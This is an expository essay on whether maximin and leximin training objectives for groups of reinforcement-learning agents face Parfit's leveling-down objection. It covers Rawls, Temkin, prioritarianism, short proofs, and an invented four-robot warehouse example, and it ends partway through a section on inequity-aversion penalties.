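# The leveling-down objection to maximin and leximin objectives for groups of agents

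## What do maximin and leximin tell a group of agents to do?

Maximin and leximin are rules for ranking outcomes that affect several parties. Maximin ranks an outcome by how well the worst-off party fares. Leximin starts the same way, but when the worst-off fare equally well in two outcomes, it compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Both rules come from political philosophy and welfare economics, where the parties are people or social classes. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, now use maximin as a training objective, usually citing fairness as the reason.

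Critics have long objected that egalitarian principles imply it is in one way good to make some people worse off while helping nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the leveling-down objection. Whether a similar objection applies to maximin and leximin for a group of learning agents depends on how the two rules rank outcomes.

### Agents, joint policies and returns

An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. When several agents share an environment, each agent's reward can depend on what all of them do. The standard model is the Markov game. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities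 of moving from one state to the next given everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each agent.

A joint policy, written $\pi$, fixes a policy for every agent. When the agents follow it for one episode, each ends up with a total reward, called its return. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, adds up the rewards over 1,000 steps, while Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, let the process run forever and give later rewards less weight. This choice doesn't affect anything below. Because most environments involve chance, the quantity of interest is usually the expected return $J_i(\pi)$, the average that agent $i$ would collect over many episodes. The list of all the agents' expected returns, $(J_1(\pi), \dots, J_n(\pi))$, is the return profile of the joint policy.

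With a single agent, every criterion for a good group outcome reduces to maximizing that agent's return (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). The same holds when all agents receive an identical reward. The difficulty begins when rewards differ, because the joint policy that is best for one agent may be bad for another.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi use a small game in which player X would like to see a movie and player Y a ballet, but each would rather join the other than go alone. If both see the movie, X gets 2 and Y gets 1; if both see the ballet, X gets 1 and Y gets 2; if they split up, both get 0. Over two evenings, two movies give the return profile (4, 2), and one of each gives (3, 3). X does better under the first plan and Y under the second, so the returns alone don't determine which plan the group should follow. The designer has to choose a welfare function,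 a rule that turns a return profile into one number for training to increase. Adding the returns gives 6 for both plans, while taking the lowest return gives 2 for two movies and 3 for one of each.

The choice of welfare function doesn't always matter, even when agents' interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma that Garrido-Merchán works through, mutual cooperation gives (3, 3), mutual defection (1, 1), and one-sided defection (5, 0) or (0, 5), so mutual cooperation has both the highest sum and the highest minimum. The choice did matter in Zhang and Shah's simulated factory, which shares out 20 resources among four agents. The policy with the highest sum gave the agents 117, 184, 291 and 444, while the policy that was best by their fairness criterion gave each of them about 251. The total fell by roughly 3 percent and the lowest return more than doubled, which looks like a good trade-off,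 but other cases can be less favorable.

### The rules, and two conditions to test them against

Let $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ and $v = (v_1, \dots, v_n)$ be two return profiles. The definitions below follow *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002), a survey of how economists aggregate individual welfare.

The **utilitarian sum** adds all returns with equal weight, and $u$ is at least as good as $v$ exactly when

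$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i .$$

**Maximin** looks at one entry only. Here $u$ is at least as good as $v$ exactly when

$$\min_i u_i \;\ge\; \min_i v_i .$$

Maximin therefore ranks two profiles with the same minimum as equal, whatever their other values. Shenoy and Martin (1983) make the same observation about Rawls's difference principle, the political principle from which maximin descends, in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*.

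**Leximin** needs the returns in order, from lowest to highest: $u_{(1)} \le u_{(2)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$. Then $u$ is better than $v$ exactly when there is a position $k$ such that

$$u_{(j)} = v_{(j)} \text{ for all } j < k, \quad \text{and} \quad u_{(k)} > v_{(k)} .$$

If the two sorted lists are identical, the profiles tie. Sorting ignores the agents' names, so the second-lowest agent in $u$ may be a different agent from the second-lowest in $v$. Leximin is awkward for anyone who wants a single number to optimize, because no formula that assigns one real number to each profile reproduces its ranking over all possible profiles.

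All three rules assume that returns can be compared across agents. The sum requires that one more unit of return mean the same for every agent. Maximin and leximin require that levels of return be comparable. Otherwise "the lowest return" has no meaning, since multiplying one agent's rewards by ten could change which agent has the lowest return. From here on, we assume that returns are comparable in both respects. Some comparison between agents is hard to avoid. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if a ranking treats all agents alike and stays the same however each agent's returns are separately shifted and rescaled, then it ranks all profiles equally.

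Two further conditions, both named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, say when one profile is better without weighing one agent's gain against another's loss.

- **Weak Pareto:** if every agent is strictly better off in $u$ than in $v$, then $u$ is better. In symbols, if $u_i > v_i$ for all $i$, then $u$ ranks above $v$.
- **Strong Pareto:** if at least one agent is better off in $u$ and none is worse off, then $u$ is better. In symbols, if $u_i \ge v_i$ for all $i$ and $u_i > v_i$ for some $i$, then $u$ ranks above $v$.

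The strong condition is harder for a rule to satisfy because it covers more pairs of profiles. It applies even when one agent gains and all the others neither gain nor lose, which the weak condition does not cover.

### From Rawls to reinforcement learning

Maximin owes its prominence to the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) argued that the better prospects of the better-off are just only if they are part of a scheme that improves the prospects of the least advantaged. He called this the difference principle rather than "maximin", a term he kept for a rule for choice under great uncertainty. He applied the principle to the basic institutions of a society and measured people's positions by goods such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. He also stated a "lexical" version, which moves on to the second worst-off when the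 worst-off are at the same level either way. For this version he cited the economist Amartya Sen, who, according to Asheim and Zuber, had suggested the lexicographic form in 1970.

Network engineers studied maximin as a way of sharing out resources, and Zhang and Shah, citing both them and Rawls, brought it to groups of agents that act over many steps. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts their work among the early attempts at fairness in that setting. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, gave a learning algorithm for the same goal. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi list it under the name "minimum welfare", as

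$$\max_{\pi} \, \min_{i} \, J_i(\pi),$$

or in words, "maximize the minimum expected return". Gallego sets the sum and "Rawlsian maximin" side by side as alternative targets for a group of ten agents, and *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a family of objectives that approaches the Rawlsian minimum as a parameter, alpha, grows. The formula made the journey. Rawls's restrictions on where to apply it mostly did not.

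The "minimum expected return" depends on whether one averages returns before or after taking the minimum across agents. Suppose a fair coin decides, once per episode, whether X and Y both see the movie or both see the ballet. In every episode one player gets 2 and the other gets 1, so each expects 1.5. Averaging first therefore gives a minimum of 1.5, while taking the minimum within each episode and then averaging gives 1. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* uses an intermediate method, taking the lowest expected return from each starting state and then averaging over starting states. The example that follows averages first, so the worst-off agent is the one with the lowest average return.

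### Four robots, four policies

*Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated warehouse in which robots fetch requested shelves and carry them to a delivery zone. Each robot earns a reward of 1 for every requested shelf it delivers and 0 otherwise. Researchers still use four-robot versions as a benchmark, as in *Coordination Matters* (2026).

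Suppose four such robots work together and robot 1 has a handicap, such as a bad wheel. The group can follow one of four joint policies, and the average deliveries per episode for each are invented numbers. Under A, every robot works at full pace. Under B, robots 2, 3 and 4 each stop after two deliveries, which does not help robot 1. Under C, the same three robots spend most of their time keeping the aisles clear for robot 1, which then makes slightly more deliveries. Under D, the robots mostly block one another.

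| Policy | Return profile | Sum | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 10, 10, 10) | 32 | 2 |
| B | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| C | (2.1, 3, 3, 3) | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| D | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 |

The sum ranks the policies A, C, B, D. Maximin ranks C first, because its minimum of 2.1 is the highest, then A and B tied, then D. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest returns, which are 10 in A and 2 in B, so it ranks the policies C, A, B, D.

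Everyone agrees that D is the worst policy. Each robot delivers less under D than under any other policy, so weak Pareto alone ranks it last. Ranking the other policies raises two separate problems.

Suppose first that A and B are the only policies available. Robot 1 is then a *stuck agent*, meaning that its return stays at 2 whatever the group does. If the group moves from A to B, the other three robots make 24 fewer deliveries per episode and nobody gains. This is leveling down, since it removes all the inequality purely by lowering those at the top. Maximin ranks A and B equally, so a group that has learned B would not improve its maximin score by switching to A. Strong Pareto and leximin both rank A higher. Zhang and Shah saw that a maximin policy can waste returns in this way, and added a very small multiple of the average return to their objective to prevent it.

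Rawls knew of the gap too, but thought it would hardly matter in practice. He expected that when the better-off could gain a good deal, a society could always find some way to pass part of the gain to the worse-off. That may be true of societies with taxes and public services, but it isn't guaranteed in a warehouse, where extra deliveries by robot 3 won't repair robot 1's wheel.

In the comparison between A and C, robot 1 is no longer stuck, but it is a *costly agent*, meaning that helping it a little makes the others much worse off. Policy C gives robot 1 a tenth of a delivery more per episode and takes seven deliveries from each of the other three, so they lose 210 deliveries for each one that robot 1 gains. Both maximin and leximin still rank C above A. They would do so even if robot 1's return rose only to 2.001, because any difference in the lowest return, however small, determines the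 ranking. This ranking violates neither Pareto condition, since robot 1 gains. D'Aspremont and Gevers report this absolute priority for the slightest gain of the worst-off as a criticism of both rules. Leximin's tie-breaking doesn't address the criticism, because the lowest returns under A and C are not tied.

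## What is the leveling-down objection, and what was it aimed at?

When robots 2, 3 and 4 stop after two deliveries each, the inequality between the robots disappears, but nobody gains. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the text of a 1991 lecture, Parfit used similar cases involving people to test the belief that equality is good in itself.

He gives each person in a case a number for how well off they are. Each unit is a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it, so a rise from 99 to 100 benefits someone as much as a rise from 9 to 10. He also assumes that nobody in his cases deserves to be better off than anyone else or has a special claim to the goods in question.

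### Two kinds of egalitarian

Inequality often has bad effects, such as causing envy or putting some people in the power of others. Someone who objects only to these effects has no complaint about an inequality that lacks them. Parfit divided people who object to inequality even without such effects into telic and deontic egalitarians. Telic egalitarians believe that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians believe that people should sometimes aim for equality, but for some reason other than making the outcome better, such as a right to equal shares. They object to injustice, which on their view requires wrongdoing.

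Telic and deontic egalitarians can disagree about a case that Parfit calls the Divided World. Half of humanity lives on one side of the Atlantic at level 100, the other half lives on the other side at level 200, and neither half knows that the other exists. The inequality has no effects and nobody brought it about, so a deontic egalitarian has no ground for complaint. A telic egalitarian can still call the inequality bad, and perhaps bad enough that it would be better if everyone were at 140, even though the average would fall from 150.

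Telic egalitarians also differ in what else they value. Pure egalitarians care about equality alone, so they can't even explain why it would be worse for everyone to be equally badly off than equally well off. Pluralist egalitarians think it better if there is more equality and also better if people are better off, and they weigh the two against each other. Parfit compares three outcomes:

- everyone at 150
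- half at 199 and half at 200
- half at 101 and half at 200

A pure egalitarian ranks "everyone at 150" first because it contains no inequality, while a utilitarian ranks it last because it has the lowest average. Most pluralists would rank it in the middle, because they would accept a one-point gap to give everyone about 50 more points, but not a 99-point gap to raise the average by half a point.

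### The objection

Telic egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself, which implies that its disappearance is in one way a change for the better, however it comes about. Suppose a misfortune leaves the better-off exactly as badly off as everyone else. Some people have lost and nobody has gained, but the inequality is gone, so a telic egalitarian has to agree that things are in one way better. Many people find that absurd, and Parfit named the problem the leveling-down objection.

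In his main example, Parfit argues that on the telic view, blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, even if nobody received their eyes. The example is a case of leveling down only if the blind get nothing. Parfit also imagines a world in which all children are born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons transplant one eye from each sighted twin to its sibling. He was inclined to think this policy justified. Forced transplants may be disturbing, but they aren't leveling down, because they give sight to someone who would otherwise have none.

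The objection doesn't depend on anyone doing wrong. If a natural disaster destroys the extra resources of the better-off and helps nobody, a telic egalitarian who counts inequality in resources as bad must still say that the loss is good in one way. So pointing out that blinding people would violate their rights doesn't answer the objection. Deontic egalitarians can avoid the problem because they don't hold that inequality is bad in itself. They can say that the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of the others, but no claim to have the others brought down.

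### Why "better in one way" is enough

A natural response is that no sensible egalitarian would blind anybody. Pluralists care about sight as well as equality, and they conclude that a world where everyone is blind is much worse all things considered. Parfit granted this from the start. He also asked how far pluralists can go in giving weight to equality, using these three outcomes:

| Outcome | Worse-off half | Better-off half | Average |
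|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unequal, nobody loses | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Unequal, half lose | 70 | 200 | 135 |

Strong egalitarians believe that inequality can make an outcome worse on balance even when it is worse for nobody. They could therefore prefer an outcome with everyone at 100 to one with half at 100 and half at 200. Moderate egalitarians believe that in such cases the benefits to the better-off always outweigh the inequality. They can still care a good deal about equality, and may hold that half at 70 and half at 200 is worse than everyone at 100, although the better-off gain 100 points each and the worse-off lose only 30.

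Parfit thought that moderates had a stable position. When nobody loses, a large inequality can arise only from large gains, so the badness of the inequality grows roughly in step with the benefit. He acknowledged in a note that this depends on how inequality is measured, and credited Shelly Kagan with a possible counterexample. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, one person rises from 100 to 101 and the rest stay at 100. Total well-being rises by 1, but if the badness of inequality is the sum of everyone's shortfall from the best-off person, it rises by 999. Moderates who use this measure must therefore give a point of shortfall less than 1/999 of the weight of a point of well-being. Parfit preferred measures on which, he thought, the loss of equality in such a case would be small. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*,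 argues that if the badness of inequality is a sum of individual complaints, the objection leaves it with minimal weight.

Even a moderate who gets every overall verdict right hasn't answered the objection, as Parfit (2012) explains in *Another Defence of the Priority View*. A moral theory includes claims about which facts can make an outcome better or worse, and people can reject the theory because those claims are implausible. Suppose that, according to some theory, an earthquake is in one way better if it strikes on a Tuesday, but the deaths always outweigh this benefit. The theory would never imply that an earthquake is good overall, but it would still be false. Similarly, if there is nothing good about everyone's being blind, then a theory that implies this is in one way good is mistaken, however much weight it gives to the loss of sight.

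In 1991 Parfit said that the leveling-down objection had "great force" against telic egalitarianism but was not decisive. In 2012 he repeated that it isn't absurd to think universal misfortune is in one way better because it leaves everyone equal, though he found this very hard to believe.

### Must a bad outcome be bad for someone?

The philosopher Larry Temkin believes that making everyone blind would be better in one respect than leaving only some people blind. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that the objection gets much of its force from a general premise, which he calls the Slogan and Parfit calls the Person-affecting Claim. As Temkin interprets it, one outcome cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect, and the same holds for "better". If the Slogan is true, it is a serious problem for telic egalitarianism,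 because making the sighted blind is better for nobody.

Temkin's main counterexample involves two afterlives. In one, saints and sinners fare as they deserve. In the other, nobody is worse off than in the first, but the sinners fare better than the saints. The Slogan implies that the second afterlife is not worse in any respect. Temkin thinks most people would disagree, because it is less just.

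The philosopher John Broome replied that injustice is bad for those who suffer it, so the second afterlife is worse for the saints. Temkin asks us to suppose that the saints are unaware of the sinners, and doubts that their lives would then be any worse. He also argues that a world containing only flourishing sinners would still involve an injustice, but one that surely isn't bad for the sinners. Broome answered that retributive justice only concerns how people fare relative to one another, so a world without saints contains no injustice. Temkin thinks this account is incomplete, because punishing an innocent person is unjust regardless of how anyone else is doing.

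Someone who believes in desert will probably agree with Temkin here. Parfit didn't believe in desert, but he still thought the example counted against the premise. He rejected retribution because it seemed to require an impossible kind of free will. If such free will were possible, he thought, it wouldn't be enough to object that punishment benefits nobody.

So the premise looks doubtful. Temkin says he doesn't understand how anyone could give it up and still find the leveling-down objection crushing. Without the premise, he argues, opponents of equality are merely insisting that he is wrong. He thinks it is unfair, and therefore bad, that some people are blind through no fault of their own while others can see. He accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in this respect, but denies that anyone should bring it about, because equality "is not all that matters."

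Parfit replied in 2012 that the objection never depended on the premise. It depends only on the narrower judgment that nothing would be good about misfortunes that brought everyone down to the same low level. Someone can think that keeping a promise makes the world better even when it benefits nobody, and still see nothing good in universal blindness. Smilansky (2015), in *Reflections on Equality, Value and Paradox*, gives this some support. He argues that making some people worse off with no gain to anyone is an ordinary and even necessary part of moral practice, but that the objection remains powerful against egalitarians.

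Temkin has therefore undermined one argument for the objection but not the judgment about the case. People who share that judgment have a reason to reject telic egalitarianism, while Temkin, who doesn't share it, has little reason to change his view. This roughly fits the phrase "forceful but not decisive."

Another way to resist the objection is to say that inequality is always bad for the people who are worse off, so leveling down would benefit them. Parfit found this implausible too. In the Divided World, it would mean that Europeans became better off whenever Americans they had never heard of became poorer. Even if that were true, inequality could still vanish through disasters that left everyone worse off overall.

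### Can equality be good only when it helps?

Some egalitarians have tried to define the value of equality so that leveling down doesn't count as an improvement in any way. The economist S. Subramanian proposes one such definition in *Are egalitarians really vulnerable to the Levelling-Down Objection* (2011), where a pluralist makes two commitments. Of two distributions with the same total, the more equal is better, and of two perfectly equal distributions, the one with the larger total is better. Neither commitment applies to (10, 100) and (10, 10), because the totals differ and only one of the distributions is equal. A pluralist therefore doesn't have to call (10, 10) better in any way.

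This is consistent, but critics will ask why the inequality in (10, 100) counts against it when the alternative is (55, 55) but not when the alternative is (10, 10). Subramanian considers the demand for a further judgment perverse, but it seems a reasonable one to make of someone who says that inequality is bad in itself.

The philosopher Andrew Mason proposed a direct answer to the objection, conditional egalitarianism, which holds that equality is valuable in itself, but only when it benefits at least one individual. Nils Holtug gives two arguments against this view in *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism* (2007). He finds no plausible explanation of why equality should be valuable in itself only when it benefits someone. He also argues that the view violates transitivity, the rule that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.

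In *Prioritarianism*, Weber (2014) describes a two-step change that clearly shows how transitivity can fail. For illustration, one group could be at 100 and another at 200.

1. The worse-off group rises to 101 and the better-off group falls to 99. The gap shrinks and one group gains, so a conditional egalitarian can call this better with respect to equality.
2. Both groups move to 100. The gap closes and the group that was at 99 gains, so this is better with respect to equality as well.

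By transitivity, (100, 100) should be better than (100, 200) with respect to equality. But the conditional egalitarian has to deny this, because moving directly from (100, 200) to (100, 100) is leveling down and benefits nobody.

In *Positional conditional egalitarianism*, Oshitani tries to repair the view by comparing positions instead of particular individuals, so it doesn't matter who occupies which position. This fixes the example. With positions listed from lowest to highest, the first step changes (100, 200) to (99, 101), so both positions fall and the step no longer qualifies. But with three groups, the problem can return if a gain to any one position is enough for a step to qualify. Moving from (100, 100, 200) to (99, 110, 110) raises the middle position, and then moving to (100, 100, 100) raises the lowest. Both steps qualify, but together they level down. A successful repair would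 need a stricter condition, and Holtug's request for an explanation would apply to it too.

In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill (2008) argues that inequality is bad because of the relations between people that it produces, including stigma, domination and servility, rather than bad in itself. Suppose that half of a class-divided society is at 100 and half at 150. O'Neill would say that a classless society with everyone at 99 is better in one way. This is not odd, because ending domination is an identifiable improvement.

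O'Neill thinks philosophers have misunderstood the objection in two ways. First, he denies that only telic egalitarians face it. A deontic egalitarian who recognizes a duty to promote equality also has a reason to level down, even if other reasons usually outweigh it. That seems right, although it doesn't apply to deontic egalitarians whose only duty is to raise the worse-off. Second, he thinks pluralists can fully answer the objection by saying that equality is one value among several. But Parfit's later point about moral theories applies here, because an implausible reason doesn't become more plausible when other reasons outweigh it.

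O'Neill's hardest case supports Parfit. Half of a society has a well-being of 150 and dominates the other half, which has 100. Then everyone falls to 75, and the two groups take turns oppressing each other. Well-being is now equal, but there is more domination than before. O'Neill agrees that nothing has improved, and finds the telic egalitarian's contrary view unintelligible. He still concludes that the objection has no independent force, because the real fault is the claim that inequality is bad in itself. But Parfit wanted to test that claim, and counterexamples generally work by exposing such faults.

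### Priority without equality

Parfit thought that many people who call themselves egalitarians care less about equality than about those who are badly off. He offered them what he called the Priority View, now usually known as prioritarianism: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Prioritarians believe that a benefit to a badly off person matters more because that person's absolute level is low, whether or not anyone else is better off. Parfit compares this to the way people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if there were nobody lower down.

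A prioritarian can still prefer everyone at 140 in the Divided World, because the 40 points that the worse-off gain may matter more than the 60 that the better-off lose. But prioritarians see nothing good in leveling down. A loss matters less when the person is better off, but it is still a loss, and leveling down benefits nobody in return.

Ingmar Persson denies that prioritarians have this advantage. One of his arguments, as Temkin reconstructs it, is that prioritarians must reject the idea behind the Slogan, that a change can improve an outcome only to the extent that it benefits people. They believe that ten points for a badly off person improve the outcome more than ten points for a well-off person, although both benefit equally. So they can't appeal to that idea when they criticize egalitarians. This is a fair point against any prioritarian who does, but Parfit's version of the leveling-down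 objection doesn't rely on that idea.

Persson also argues that leveling down is in one way better by prioritarians' own standards. As Weber reports the argument, leveling down removes the benefits with the least moral value, which raises the average moral value of those that remain. Suppose that each point up to 100 has a weight of 1 and each point above 100 has a weight of one half. If one person is at 100 and another at 200, their 300 points have a weighted total of 250, or about 0.83 per point. Bringing the second person down to 100 leaves 200 points with a weighted total of 200, or 1 per point. Weber replies that prioritarians care about the total, which falls by 50 in this example, and give no value to the average. Porter (2011), in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*, points out that Persson's argument depends on the claim that someone who is indifferent to changes in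 the average must also be indifferent to changes in the overall value.

Weber's response to Brown's *Giving Up Levelling Down* (2003) is similar. According to Weber, Brown argues that prioritarians too must call the leveled-down outcome better with respect to equality. Weber replies that they can accept this description without embarrassment because they don't value equality for its own sake.

In his reply to Porter, Persson (2010) says he doesn't find the leveling-down objection serious for either view. He thinks a worse problem for prioritarians is that they must favor spreading a given quantity of welfare over as many recipients as possible, so that each receives a minimal benefit. That problem may matter for population ethics, but it doesn't arise in the same way for a group whose membership is fixed.

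Parfit attacked the belief that a gap between people is bad in itself. Maximin and leximin compare levels and don't measure that gap. In an appendix on Rawls, Parfit described the difference principle as apparently an extreme version of the Priority View. A telic egalitarian who cared about the robots' returns would have to say that the fall from (2, 10, 10, 10) to (2, 2, 2, 2) was in one way an improvement. Neither maximin nor leximin counts the fall as an improvement in any way.

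## Can maximin or leximin recommend making every agent worse off?

Neither maximin nor leximin can recommend making every agent worse off, as long as the designer applies the rule to each agent's expected return over the whole episode. Maximin can rank a wasteful policy as equal to a better one, while leximin always ranks the better one higher. Some other fairness objectives do rank a loss for everyone above the status quo, and maximin and leximin can do the same if a designer applies them to the wrong quantities, such as the rewards at each step.

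### Two short proofs

Suppose that every agent has a lower return in $v$ than in $u$, and let agent $k$ be one with the lowest return in $u$. Then

$$\min_i v_i \;\le\; v_k \;<\; u_k \;=\; \min_i u_i ,$$

so maximin ranks $u$ above $v$. This is weak Pareto. If some agents lose and the rest stay where they are, the strict inequality in the middle may become an equality. The two profiles can then tie, but $v$ still can't come out ahead.

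Policies A and B, with (2, 10, 10, 10) and (2, 2, 2, 2) deliveries, tie under maximin because the worst-off robot makes 2 deliveries in each. If they are the only policies available, an algorithm that ends up with B fully satisfies the objective. The policies would still tie if the other three robots made a thousand deliveries each under A, so maximin places no limit on the waste.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) treats strong Pareto, which it calls monotonicity, as the most basic requirement for a welfare function. Maximin fails this requirement. The paper describes its "egalitarian" welfare function as maximizing the lowest utility and then, subject to that, the next lowest, which is leximin. But it also presents the function as the limit of a family of averages that put more and more weight on low values. For positive returns,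 every average in that family rises when any one agent gains, but their limit is the minimum. Someone who programs the limit therefore gets maximin, with its ties, rather than the leximin rule described in words.

For leximin, suppose that no agent is worse off in $u$ than in $v$ and at least one is better off. Take any position $k$ in the sorted lists. The $k$ agents with the lowest returns in $u$ all have at most $u_{(k)}$ there, and they have no more than that in $v$. So at least $k$ entries of $v$ are no higher than $u_{(k)}$, which means that

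$$v_{(k)} \le u_{(k)} \quad \text{for every } k .$$

The sorted lists can't be identical, because the returns in $u$ have a larger sum. At the first position where the lists differ, $u$ must have the higher value, so leximin ranks $u$ above $v$. Leximin therefore satisfies strong Pareto, which completely rules out leveling down.

### Three answers in Rawls

Rawls's text is less clear about such ties than the two formulas are. In the appendix to his lecture, Parfit looks at a passage in which Rawls compares two people at the same level with an alternative in which one stays there and the other is better off. With the robots' numbers, this would be a choice between (2, 2) and (2, 10). Parfit finds three incompatible answers in Rawls's text.

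Rawls writes that an equal distribution is to be preferred unless another distribution makes both people better off. A principle of this kind would favor (2, 2) over (2, 10), and so would recommend leveling down. Rawls also draws a diagram in which all points where one person has 2 and the other has at least 2 are equally good, as under maximin. A few pages later he writes that the difference principle is compatible with efficiency, which implies that (2, 10) is better, as under leximin.

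Parfit argues for the third answer, although he admits that the text supports it less often. One reason is that Rawls's lexical version of the principle requires it. Another is that Rawls's main argument supports it. In that argument, people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will occupy. They want as much as possible for themselves and don't care how much others have, so they would have no reason to reject a gain for the better-off that doesn't harm the worse-off, since they might turn out to be among the better-off.

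Parfit also explains the sentences that point the other way. Rawls often assumed that the positions of different groups are "close-knit", meaning that any change in one group's level changes the levels of all the others. An inequality that doesn't help the worst-off must then harm them, so cases like (2, 2) against (2, 10) can't arise, but the assumption is false when the group includes a stuck agent.

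The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that the confusion was about more than wording. According to *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* (Gibson, 2021), Cohen distinguished two versions of the principle. The first forbids inequalities unless they make the worst-off better off, while the second requires only that the worst-off be as well off as possible. Only the second permits a change from (5, 8) to (5, 10). Cohen argued that the two versions rest on different reasons, the first on the unfairness of inequality to those at the bottom and the second on support for anything that is good for some and bad for none.

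Gibson replies that Rawls did not need to give a general answer about how (5, 8) compares with (5, 10), because his principle expresses fair terms of cooperation and applies to a society's main institutions. This seems right about Rawls, but it doesn't help someone writing a training objective. The algorithm will score both profiles, so the designer has to decide whether the second is worse than the first, equal to it or better.

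### Maximin is not a compromise between equality and efficiency

People often describe maximin as a very egalitarian way of balancing equality against efficiency. If it were, one might expect it to count leveling down as a gain in equality, even if the loss in efficiency outweighed it. Parfit thought that Rawls's absolute priority for the worst-off needed some support from equality, since someone who cares only about absolute levels has little reason to let the smallest gain to the worst-off outweigh everything else. He mentions Brian Barry's defense, which starts from equal shares and then allows any departure that isn't worse for the worst-off.

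Other philosophers and economists have tried to make this sort of defense rigorous by deriving maximin from seemingly weak conditions about equality and efficiency. Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, accepts that the existing derivations are valid but argues that they all fail because their conditions contradict one another under any reasonable meaning of "more equal".

His example compares (9, 15, 15) with (14, 14, 50). Maximin ranks the second profile higher, because 14 is more than 9. Neither profile is better position by position, since the second has a higher lowest and highest value but a lower middle one. So efficiency, in the sense that these proofs use, doesn't decide between them. Barrett then shows that (9, 15, 15) is the more equal profile, using the standard principle that a transfer from a worse-off person to a better-off one increases inequality:

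1. Start with (9, 15, 15). Take 8 from the person at 9 and give it to one of the others, which gives (1, 15, 23). This is less equal.
2. Take 14 from the person at 15 and give it to the person at 23. The result is (1, 1, 37), which is less equal again.
3. Add 13 to everyone, which gives (14, 14, 50). The gaps between people haven't changed.

Someone who measures inequality by absolute gaps must therefore say that (14, 14, 50) is the less equal profile. Someone who measures it by ratios can reach the same conclusion. Two transfers, each from a worse-off agent to a better-off one, turn (9, 15, 15) into (7, 15, 17) and then (7, 7, 25). Doubling every number then gives (14, 14, 50) without changing any ratio. Someone who uses a measure between these two must also agree, because doubling keeps the ratios and widens the gaps.

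One of the derivations, by the economist Bertil Tungodden, gives equality absolute priority whenever efficiency doesn't determine the choice. On any of these measures, that condition selects (9, 15, 15), while the conclusion it is supposed to support selects (14, 14, 50). Barrett's definition of maximin doesn't specify how to break ties, so his argument applies to leximin too. He leaves open whether there are other good reasons to put the worst-off first.

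Wanting a balance between equality and total return is therefore a poor reason to choose maximin for a group of agents. Objectives that add up returns and subtract a penalty for inequality do balance the two, and they are the ones that can level down.

### Objectives that do level down

A simple example is the mean return minus the gap between the highest and lowest returns. Under policy A, the robots average 8 deliveries and the gap is also 8, so A scores 0. Under policy D, each robot makes one delivery, so the mean is 1, the gap is 0 and D scores 1. This objective ranks D above A, even though robot 1 makes one fewer delivery under D and each of the others makes nine fewer. Policy B scores 2 and policy C scores 1.875, so A ranks last.

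The trouble comes from the size of the penalty. Write the objective as

$$W(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \;-\; \lambda\,\bigl(\max_i u_i - \min_i u_i\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the gap. If the best-off agent alone gains one unit, the mean rises by $1/n$ and the penalty rises by $\lambda$. So if $\lambda$ is greater than $1/n$, the gain lowers the score. The designer then has an objective that can favor a loss for everyone, because a large enough loss at the top will pay for small losses everywhere else. If $\lambda$ is less than $1/n$, every agent's return has a positive weight in the total and the objective satisfies strong Pareto. For four robots the limit is 0.25, and for a hundred agents it is 0.01, so in a large group a safe penalty on this gap can hardly matter.

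A different measure of inequality allows a larger $\lambda$. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ times the average absolute difference between the returns of two agents picked at random. A gain of one unit for the best-off agent then raises the penalty by only $2\lambda/n$, and the objective satisfies strong Pareto for any $\lambda$ below one half, however many agents there are. Parfit's moderate egalitarians likewise needed a measure of inequality that doesn't grow much faster than the benefits that cause it.

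Researchers have trained agents with a penalty of this kind. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, start from a formula in behavioral economics. If $r_1, \dots, r_N$ are the payoffs of $N$ players, player $i$ has the utility

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

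The term with $\alpha_i$ penalizes an agent for having less than others, which they compare to envy, and the term with $\beta_i$ penalizes it for having more, which they compare to guilt. This $\alpha_i$ is unrelated to alpha-fairness. They got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

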